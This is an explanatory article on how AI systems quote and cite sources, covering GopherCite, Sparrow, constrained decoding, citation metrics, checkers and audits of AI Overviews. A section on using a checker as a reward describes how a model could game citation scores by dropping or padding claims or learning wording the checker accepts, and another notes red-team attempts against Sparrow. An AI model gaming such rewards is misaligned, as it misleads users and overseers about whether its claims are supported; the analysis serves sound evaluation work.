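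The answers in this experiment come from the dataset's own annotators, so nearly all of them should be correct. The results therefore show that raters withhold approval from a true claim when its evidence is inadequate, but they don't give a false positive rate, which would require wrong answers with quotations attached. A random sentence is also among the easiest kinds of bad evidence to spot. A misleading quotation is much harder to detect when a reward model has selected it from dozens because raters are likely to accept it.

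The raters also rejected 19 of the 115 human answers that came with a paragraph chosen by a person. Some of those paragraphs may have been poor evidence, but some of the rejections were probably mistakes. If so, even a perfect system would not score 100% on this test.

### Declining to answer

The researchers also set a threshold for the reward model's score, and if even the best response falls below it, the system replies "I don't know". With a higher threshold, the system attempts fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are good. The announcement calls this a core contribution of the work.

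When GopherCite attempted about 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. Without a threshold, about 80 of its answers to 100 Natural Questions questions are good in this sense and 20 are bad. If it declines the 30 lowest-scoring ones and 90% of the rest are good, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, avoiding 13 bad answers but losing 17 good ones. Declining 30 questions at random would avoid only 6 bad answers and lose 24 good ones. By the same calculation, on ELI5 it avoids about 19 of 33 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

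The researchers also tried using the probability that the writing model assigned to its response, but the reward model's score worked better. This is not surprising, since the reward model was trained on people's judgments of whether responses were supported, whereas a response can be improbable just because of its wording.

GopherCite's 90% pass rate is higher than that of the human answers, but the comparison is uneven because GopherCite could decline questions, while the human baseline had to cover every one. Menick and colleagues left it to future work to compare GopherCite with people who may also decline.

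The threshold relies on the reward model's score, which reflects how well the evidence appears to support the claim. A false answer with a convincing quotation will therefore score highly, and a threshold high enough to withhold it would also withhold many true answers with weaker quotations. The results show that declining removes many unsupported answers, but the researchers did not measure how many false ones it removes.

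### One quotation or several

The clearest advantage of GopherCite's design over WebGPT's is that it lets researchers measure how often a claim had support, whereas a preference for one paragraph over another does not show how many claims in the preferred paragraph had support.

The evidence for many claims doesn't fit in a single quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Unless a source states this directly, the evidence would have to list every president's occupations. Other claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them. Irving told Filan that the team never thought one quotation was enough. They wanted to get single quotations working before moving on to several quotations and to opponents who can reply with their own.

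GopherCite also never learned to search, so it can use only the results for the user's original wording. But it has much more of each page available than WebGPT does when it writes its answer, up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The two systems therefore lose the surrounding text at different points. In WebGPT, it is gone before the model writes the answer. In GopherCite, the model's input can include an important qualification that the rater never sees. GopherCite is thus better placed to quote fairly, but its training does not specifically reward it for doing so.

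WebGPT and GopherCite also differ in how they decline to answer. Some of WebGPT's human demonstrations dodged the question, so the model learned to do the same, and its training determines when it does. GopherCite always writes an answer, and the developers decide afterwards how strict the threshold for declining should be, which they can change without any retraining.

### Sparrow and evidence in conversation

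A chatbot that quoted a source in every reply would be tiresome to talk to. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that searches Google when evidence would help and otherwise replies without searching. Participants compared several replies to the same message, some with evidence from the web and some without. The reward model trained on their choices could therefore learn both which replies were more useful and when a reply should include evidence.

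As with GopherCite, DeepMind asked raters whether each of Sparrow's answers was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. It explained that it chose these questions because verifying whether the answers are correct is difficult even for experts. For factual questions, raters judged answers both plausible and supported 78% of the time. This is close to GopherCite's 80%, but the two systems answered different questions, so the figures are weak evidence of which was better. Sparrow still sometimes made up facts or gave off-topic answers.

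In addition to support, Sparrow's training also rewarded following rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. A second reward model learned to detect when a reply broke a rule. Participants who tried to trick the trained system into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original dialogue model.

In Sparrow's comparisons, unlike WebGPT's, the same people saw replies with and without evidence. But preferences alone cannot distinguish verifiable support from persuasive support, and DeepMind reported no test of whether evidence made people's judgments more accurate.

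## How a quotation is guaranteed to be verbatim and easy to find

GopherCite's raters did not have to check whether quotations were real, because software had already ensured that they were. Without such software, a language model writes a quotation one token at a time, and any token can differ from the source. Developers can restrict what the model writes, check the quotation afterwards, or have the model identify a passage for software to copy. They can also train a model to quote more, but training alone does not guarantee that its quotations are verbatim.

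Menick and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Gopher produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time when it copied without restrictions. A small error rate per token is enough to cause this. If errors are independent, a model that copies 99.3% of tokens correctly gets a 40-token quotation entirely right about 75% of the time, and an 80-token quotation about 57% of the time.

Some newer models still make copying mistakes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code that were in the input. The two main kinds of error were replacing a word with a plausible alternative and copying past the end of the passage. The three models in the main experiments had only four to eight billion parameters, so the leading models probably copy better.

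### Restricting what the model writes

Before generating each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (32,000 for Gopher). In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, so the model can't generate them.

GopherCite's software uses the markers in the response to track which part the model is writing. The model can write any token in the claim, but the document title must exactly match the title of a document it was given. Within the quotation, the model can only continue a run of text that occurs in the source, or end the quotation. After the quotation, it can write any token again.

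Suppose that the source is one invented sentence, and that each word is a single token:

> The ferry runs daily in summer but never in winter.

1. The quotation can start with any word in the sentence. The model writes "runs".
2. In the source, only "daily" follows "runs", so the model must write "daily" or stop. It writes "daily", and then "in" by the same rule.
3. The model now gives "winter" a probability of 60%, "summer" 24%, the end marker 6% and everything else 10%. But "runs daily in" occurs only once, and "summer" comes next. The software rules out everything except "summer" and the end marker, and scales their probabilities up to 80% and 20%.

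If the quotation had started at "in", the software would have allowed either "summer" or "winter" next, because "in" occurs twice. It therefore has to track every place in the source that matches the quotation so far.

The constraint prevents the model from writing "runs daily in winter" because those four words, though all in the sentence, aren't consecutive there. The model can still end the quotation after "The ferry runs daily", since the constraint doesn't ensure that it quotes enough of the source.

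Menick and colleagues' software was an unfinished prototype, so they still had to penalise mismatched quotations during reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues propose a softer constraint called CopyGen, which also helps the model decide when to stop. CopyGen picks a candidate stretch of source text and has the model score it token by token. Correct tokens usually beat the alternatives by a wide margin, while errors cluster where the margin is narrow. CopyGen adjusts the margins slightly, using what it learned from examples, and keeps the text up to the first token whose adjusted margin falls below a threshold. This raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, but it doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

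### Checking the quotation afterwards

The model can also write freely while software searches the source for its quotation, as WebGPT's browser does. Nakano and colleagues had the browser ignore differences in capitalization and spacing. To save tokens, the model could also give only the opening and closing words of a passage. If the opening words appear more than once on the page, the software needs a rule for choosing which occurrence to use.

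Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar check in debates about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters were language models, and they put their quotations between special tags. The software converted both the quotation and the story to lower case, stripped out the punctuation, and searched for one in the other. There were three possible outcomes:

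- If the software found the quotation, it tagged it as verified.
- If it didn't, it tagged the quotation as unverified.
- If the debater had left out the tags, the software didn't check the quotation at all.

The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In a survey of 16 human judges, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations to decide, so a wrong "verified" tag could seriously mislead them.

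Ignoring small differences can make quotations match sources that mean something else. The examples in this table are invented:

| What the software ignores | Source | Quotation that also matches |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | "No, war is coming." | "No war is coming." |
| Punctuation | "Take 1.5 mg." | "Take 15 mg." |
| Upper and lower case | "They want US out of the talks." | "They want us out of the talks." |
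| Spacing | "Help is now here." | "Help is nowhere." |
| Where words begin | "She is unlikely to recover." | "likely to recover" |

In the first row, both versions become "no war is coming" once the software removes the comma and the capital letter. A debater could turn a character's warning of war into a promise of peace, and the judge would see a verified quotation. The second row assumes that the software deletes the decimal point instead of replacing it with a space.

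A stricter comparison would instead reject faithful quotations because of a curly apostrophe, a double space or a line break. Sources also change slightly when software converts them to plain text. WebGPT's browser, for example, marked superscripts with a caret and replaced images with their text descriptions. A quotation can therefore match the converted text exactly and still differ from the page a person sees.

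Software can avoid most of these errors by matching loosely but showing the rater the source's own characters. Once it has found "No, war is coming", it can display the sentence with its comma, whatever the model wrote. This would correct every row in the table except the last, for which the software must also require a quotation to start and end at word boundaries.

### Short, spliced and outdated quotations

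Very short quotations pass almost any check. The stories in Khan and colleagues' debates were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and a text that long contains most common words, so a debater who quoted only the word "never" would almost certainly get a verified tag. Menick and colleagues penalised quotations below a minimum length of five, which excludes the most trivial matches but leaves many uninformative ones.

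Splices are harder to deal with. People often shorten a quotation by replacing the middle with an ellipsis, and Menick and colleagues did this in examples they wrote for Gopher. In one, the question is which country contains the most southerly point of mainland Europe. The quotation joins the heading "Mainland Europe" to the entry for Punta de Tarifa in Spain, skipping the entry in between. Including the heading makes the quotation clearer, because the same page gives a different southernmost point for Europe as a whole.

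But a splice can reverse the meaning, as when a model quotes "The drug did not reduce pain" as "The drug did [...] reduce pain". A program that checks the two pieces separately accepts this quotation because both appear in the source. A program that requires a single unbroken passage rejects it, but also rejects the fair quotation about Europe. A sensible compromise might be to allow gaps only between whole sentences or entries, and to let the rater open each gap and read the missing text.

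Web pages can also change after the software has checked them. WebGPT saves its extracts while browsing, so raters see the words as they were then. A reader who follows the link a year later may find the sentence gone. The reader then needs a saved, dated copy of the page to tell whether the quotation was invented or the page was edited.

### Letting the model point and the software copy

The most reliable way to avoid copying errors is to have the model give only a location in the source and have software fetch the text. Simon Willison, a software developer, traces this pattern to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting". Willison notes that it used to take complicated prompts and code to build.

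Anthropic now offers this as a feature of its Claude models. *Citations* explains it with a two-sentence document: "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The software first splits the document into sentences. When a user asks what colour the grass and the sky are, Claude marks which sentence supports each part of its answer. The software turns each mark into a document number, a range of characters and the text itself. The range is 0 to 20 for the sentence about grass and 20 to 36 for the one about the sky, with the character at the end position excluded. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead of character positions.

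According to an earlier version of the page, citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This guarantee covers only the citations Claude makes. According to the current page, a response may contain a value without any citation, and developers should check for this.

Splitting the source into sentences also limits how a model can shorten a quotation. If a model points to the sentence about the ferry, the rater sees all ten words, including the part about winter. With constrained decoding, the model could have stopped after "daily". A model can still leave out the next sentence, though, and the rater then won't see any qualification it contains.

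Developers have to choose how large a unit the model can point to. OpenAI's guide to formatting citations compares three:

- **Documents** are easy for a model to cite, but the reader has to find the relevant part.
- **Blocks**, such as paragraphs, are more precise and still fairly easy for the model. OpenAI recommends them for most systems.
- **Line ranges** show the exact text, but models find them harder to cite correctly.

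The guide's sample document is an employee handbook. Its first line allows up to three days of remote work a week, the second requires a manager's approval for more, and the third mentions exceptions. Citing the first line is enough to support a claim about the three days, but citing the whole block also shows an employee that a fourth day requires a manager's approval.

In OpenAI's scheme, the model writes a short source identifier, optionally with line numbers, and the developer's software looks it up. OpenAI's guide tells developers to instruct the model never to invent identifiers. The model may not follow that instruction, so the software should also reject any identifier that doesn't match a source.

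Some similar-sounding citation formats don't locate the evidence on the cited page. OpenAI's web search tool returns the address and title of each cited page, along with start and end positions that mark the part of the model's answer that used the page, not the passage on the page. The format in Google Cloud's *Annotation* also gives positions in the response. With either format, a reader can see which sentence of the answer a page is supposed to support, but still has to search the page for the evidence.

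### Why a genuine quotation can be irrelevant

All of these checks compare a quotation only with its source, so a genuine quotation can pass them and still be irrelevant to the claim it is cited for.

Before fine-tuning Gopher, Menick and colleagues tried two ways of getting evidence for answers to 121 questions from ELI5. In the first, Gopher wrote both the answer and the quotation, and was constrained to quote the source verbatim. In the second, Gopher wrote only the answer, and a program picked the passage whose wording overlapped most with the answer. Both methods used text copied from the source, but raters found 20.7% of responses both supported and plausible with the first method, compared with 42.1% with the second.

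The choice of evidence may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods used different prompts and so produced different answers. The second method also generated an answer from each of eight search results and kept the answer with the second-highest overlap, because this had worked best in earlier tests. Still, the constraint did not enable Gopher to choose good evidence.

Constrained decoding may even make the choice of quotation worse. It looks only one token ahead, so a model can start with a promising phrase and then have to copy whatever follows it in the source. Without the constraint, the model might have invented a sentence that fitted the claim, and a check would then have warned the rater. Constraints and pointers turn such failures into genuine quotations that may be irrelevant, which are harder to notice.

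More recent models also attach genuine quotations that don't fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports on medical claims whose quotations had passed a verbatim check. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 36% of the claims from GPT-4.1 mini, 62% from GPT-5.4 mini and 79% from GPT-5 mini. By a lenient standard, the figures were between 87% and nearly 100%. Another language model judged the support, so the exact percentages depend on its reliability. Most of the claims that failed the strict standard passed the lenient one, so their quotations were apparently relevant but didn't support the whole claim. For GPT-5.4 mini, strict support fell from 77% for claims under 25 words to about 52% for claims of 35 words or more, perhaps because longer claims contain more details for a quotation to cover.

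### Training a model to quote

A model can also quote from memory, without any source in front of it. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to recite more of it. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. Software measures how much of each response appears word for word in Wikipedia, and pairs a response that quotes more with one of similar length that quotes less.
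3. The researchers train the model to prefer the response that quotes more. People don't need to rate anything.

The score in the second step is the share of 25-character sequences in a response that also occur in Wikipedia:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{25-character sequences found in Wikipedia}}{\text{all 25-character sequences in the response}}$$

A new sequence starts at every character, so the sequences overlap. One example question was who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the American basketball league. The original model named LeBron James with four, but put Bill Russell second with five. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, and its score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%.

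On Natural Questions, training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 34.9% to 54.5%. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 130%, comes from a different task, in which the model continued passages from Wikipedia. Reciting the article is a natural way to do that task, so the Natural Questions result better indicates how much the method would help a rater.

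A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a response contains useful quotations. The researchers point out that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. A copied run of 124 characters contains 100 sequences of 25 characters, and so do four separate runs of 49 characters, with 25 sequences each. The four runs could come from unrelated articles, and some could be stock phrases such as "is widely considered one of the greatest". The score also doesn't identify the article a quotation came from, so a rater would still have to look for it.

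It can even miss genuine quotations. A reference answer taken from Wikipedia scored 94.1% instead of 100%, which the researchers attributed to text processing and possibly a different version of the article.

Later work has mostly trained models to cite text they have been given, and has rewarded the choice of passage as well as the copying. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) tests each citation by changing the source. If the cited sentences are necessary, removing them should make the model much less likely to give the same response. If they are sufficient, the response should stay about as likely when only those sentences remain. Using this test to choose between candidate citations and to train the model raised citation quality by up to 5.3 points on a standard measure. A citation should score low on this test if the model could have made the claim without the source, because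 removing the passage would hardly change the response.

*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes training two small models on about 1,500 examples to cite the shortest text that is enough to support the answer. Shorter citations are quicker to read, but they can omit context that a whole sentence would include. For example, "runs daily in summer" is enough to support the claim that the ferry runs every day in July, but the reader wouldn't see the part of the sentence about winter.

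*DR Tulu* (2025), which covers models that write research reports, gives separate rewards for valid citations and for support. The first reward is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet. If a report cites five sources and one doesn't exist, the reward is 0.8. For the second, a language model judges whether the snippets support each claim fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). *REFACT* (2026) similarly combines rewards for traceable citations and correct answers when training on documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

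Exact matching takes little compute and is hard to dispute, so it is a convenient training reward. But raters need the quotation to support the claim, and rewarding that requires a judge that can make mistakes.

### Helping the rater find the passage

A genuine quotation is of limited use if the rater can't find it in the source. Mani, Liang and Lipton (2024), in *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs*, divide verification into finding the relevant passage and judging it. For a long source such as an hour-long transcript, they expect finding the passage to be harder than judging it.

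One tool helps doctors check AI-written notes against recordings of appointments. For each sentence in a note, it picks out the parts of the transcript that contain related information. Annotators considered the evidence satisfactory for 96% of sentences with the most accurate version, 94% with a faster version and 65% with a standard keyword search. The tool can also find evidence for notes written by models that weren't trained to cite anything.

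Once software has located a passage, it can show the passage in context. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* suggests letting readers expand a quotation into the full document, with the quoted words highlighted. This is easy when the system stores character positions, as Anthropic's does for plain text. With a PDF, the interface can use the page number to narrow its search for the quoted words.

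For web pages, the post recommends links that include the quoted text. The browser searches for those words when it opens the page and jumps to them. This works without any changes to the website, but if someone has edited the sentence, the reader lands at the top of the page with nothing highlighted. An interface could then offer the saved copy.

The post also proposes labelling the model's inferences and keeping them apart from the source's words. Suppose a model writes that you can't take the ferry in January and cites the timetable. The timetable states only that the ferry never runs in winter. The model has inferred that January is in winter, which is wrong if the ferry is in New Zealand. If the interface shows the source's sentence in a box and the inference outside it, the reader can see which step to check.

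In the post's suggested format, the model writes a one-line summary, quotes two to six sentences with the most important ones in bold, and then gives the date and source. Quoting several sentences gives the reader some context, but the model still chooses what to emphasise, and could bold a claim but not its qualification.

Copyright may also limit how much a model can quote. Commenters on the post reported that Claude's chat app had instructions to keep each quotation from a web source under 15 words and to quote each source only once. A reader who wanted the surrounding sentences would have to open the page.

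## Checking whether a cited passage supports the claim

After software has matched a quotation to its source, someone still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. Raters for WebGPT and GopherCite followed different instructions, so their ratings are hard to compare. Researchers now share a few definitions of support, but they apply them so differently that the same answer can score 50% or 100%.

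### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* meets it if an ordinary reader, given the source passage *P*, would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

The reader first has to understand what the statement means. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence on its own, so the annotator uses the conversation to work out who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to. The source passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader who calculates it from those dates would accept the statement.

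The standard therefore allows some inference, and readers may disagree about how much. Another passage, which gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, is cited to support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions, which the passage specifies only for the first.

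Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test and treated source quality separately. But GopherCite's raters could not mark an answer "supported" if they knew it was false.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source, but Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

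Partial support needs its own rule. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page about the heart and another about cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count towards precision. If the two pages together left part of the sentence unsupported, neither citation would count.

Here is an invented answer about an invented bridge:

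| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A, B | A gives the date; B is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 412 metres long and carries trams. | A, C | A gives the length; C mentions the trams | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It closed for repairs in 1987 and 1994. | D | D mentions only 1987 | No | 0 of 1 |
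| Engineers expect it to last another century. | None | – | No | – |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

It is easy to inflate either recall or precision alone. An answer that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Precision would be perfect in a long answer with a single good citation, but recall would be close to zero.

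The result also depends on what the auditor counts. The second and third sentences each contain two claims, so the answer has six claims, and the sources support four of them.

| What the auditor counts | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Sentences with a citation | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| All claims | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Claims with a citation | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Sentences with a citation, accepting partial support | 3 of 3 | 100% |

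Published figures differ in these ways too. *InsightRAG* (2026), which covers software that writes surveys of scientific literature, describes a checker with separate labels for full and partial support, but the reported rate combines them. *DeepTRACE* (2025) counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources backs it, so a statement with the wrong citation passes as long as a source that supports it is somewhere in the list. The paper also measures the share of listed sources that are necessary to support the answer, which is lower when many of them repeat the same fact.

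### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used their two scores to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations. In February and March 2023, they asked each one 1,450 questions, ranging from ordinary Google queries to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They hired 34 crowdworkers who had passed a screening test to judge the answers. When several crowdworkers judged the same question, they agreed more than 82% of the time.

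| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

These engines are long out of date, but the last column is still interesting because crowdworkers rated the engine with the most accurate citations the least useful and the one with the least accurate citations the most useful. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. The crowdworkers rated usefulness before they judged the citations, so they had not yet checked the answers.

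A correlation between four averages is weak evidence of a general rule, especially when the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The explanation that Liu and colleagues suggest is more convincing than the correlation. Engines that copied or closely paraphrased their sources had higher precision, because a page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but the copied sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its answer was about the wrong subject even though both citations fully supported their sentences.

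### Invented sources

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because a real source doesn't support the claim. Invented sources are much easier to detect.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems. If a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. They classed 3% to 13% of the addresses as invented, depending on the system, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

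Deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But the 10.7% is an average of only two agents, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%, so it is weak evidence about deep-research agents in general.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. It also helped only models that acted on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

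### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can link to a real source that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% of the cited records were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. Checking only whether the sources existed would have missed nearly all of the faulty citations.

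Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions and used another model to judge the citations. For the 11 leading commercial models tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

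When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

The scoring may account for part of this drop. The judge compared each claim with one source at a time, so the sentence about the bridge's length and trams would have failed twice, once for each source. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more such sentences. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. But strict scoring is unlikely to explain the whole drop to 17%.

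### Two audits of the same product

Two audits in 2026 reached very different conclusions about how often the cited pages support Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April by submitting searches that were trending on Google. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims:

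- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a cited page said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Although 89% of claims had support, only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. Error rates are much higher for whole answers than for single claims because an answer lacks full support if even one of its claims is unsupported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked full support.

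EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a project in which journalists from public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 whole answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited 3,474 AI Overviews on health questions in September. Their automated checker found that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements it could score. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

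The topic does not seem to explain the gap between the unsupported rates of 11% and 53%. Health was the best category in the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, with 95% of claims supported, though it contained only 74 overviews. But the questions were very different. Agnoli and colleagues used questions written to test chatbots, averaging 44 words, while most of the trending searches were only a few words long. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for the specific statement.

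Neither percentage is exact. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues used a checker that was too strict, and they estimated by how much.

### How good are automated checkers?

Auditors use automated checkers because checking by hand is slow. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes two annotators who checked the actions and claims in 20 research runs. Each pass took 25 to 50 hours, even at 10 to 20 seconds per item.

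A checker compares a claim with the text of the cited source and returns a label such as "supported" or "unsupported". Some checkers also return the passage on which the label is based. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an eight-billion-parameter model trained for this task. Others prompt a general language model, and the instructions they give it can change the result. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, the judge must accept a reference with no quoted text if its title suggests that the paper is relevant, whereas *InsightRAG*'s judge must not infer support from a title.

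Checkers vary in how often they agree with people. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the checker agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a checker that matched people on 98 of 100 claims and was too lenient on the other two. HallOumi matched people on 81 of 100 statements and was too strict in 16 of the 19 disagreements.

A checker with known errors can still give a usable estimate. In the sample of 100, people judged 67 statements supported, and HallOumi recognised 51 of them, or 76.1%. It also wrongly passed 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If the true share of supported statements is *S*, HallOumi should pass a share of 0.761*S* + 0.091(1 − *S*). It actually passed 47.1%, which gives

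$$S = \frac{0.471 - 0.091}{0.761 - 0.091} \approx 56.7\%$$

Agnoli and colleagues report this corrected figure with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%, which is wide because the sample was small. The top of that range is still far below the 89% in the other audit.

Agreement between two automated checkers is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In the *OpenBioRQ* audit, two language models agreed with each other at 0.755, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with a person who spot-checked the citations was only 0.29 and 0.51. That person was not an expert in biomedicine and flagged fewer citations than the models did, so the models may have been right, or they may have shared mistakes.

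Checkers have particular trouble in a few situations:

- **Partial support.** A checker with only two labels has to accept or reject the sentence about the bridge's repairs, although half of it is supported.
- **Several sources.** A checker that reads one page at a time can't combine the bridge's length from one page with its trams from another.
- **Changing pages.** Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, mainly because weather pages had changed before their software saved them.
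- **Missed claims.** Before checking, the software has to split an answer into claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, the software of Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery extracted 1,379 claims and got only 24 wrong, but it overlooked 273 facts. The checker never saw those.

### Using a checker as a reward

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to teach it to cite well. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested showed no gain in faithfulness, although the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Developers who want better citations therefore have to reward them directly, as SelfCite does.

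If a developer averaged DR Tulu's points for support (1, 0.5 or 0) over the sentences of the bridge answer, the reward would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63. The model could raise it to 0.83 by deleting the last sentence, and to 1 by deleting the third as well, without improving any citations. It could also add easy claims, such as that the bridge crosses a river, or copy sentences from its sources as Bing Chat did.

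A second reward for correct answers, as in REFACT's training, makes these shortcuts less attractive. But it doesn't help when the checker itself is wrong. HallOumi passed about 9% of unsupported statements in the sample of 100. If a model wrote 16 versions of an unsupported statement and the checker's errors were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.091)^{16} \approx 78\%$$

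Real errors are not independent, so the true chance is probably lower for many statements. But over a long training run, a model can learn which kinds of wording the checker tends to accept, so it doesn't have to rely on chance.

### When the cited page didn't produce the answer

A cited document can support a claim even if the model never used it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document influenced what the model wrote. A rater can judge support by reading the document but needs an experiment to find out whether it influenced the model.

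The paper describes one such experiment with Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four words, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably just matching words. The model did this in 12% of cases when the altered document was a random one, 57% when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

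Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

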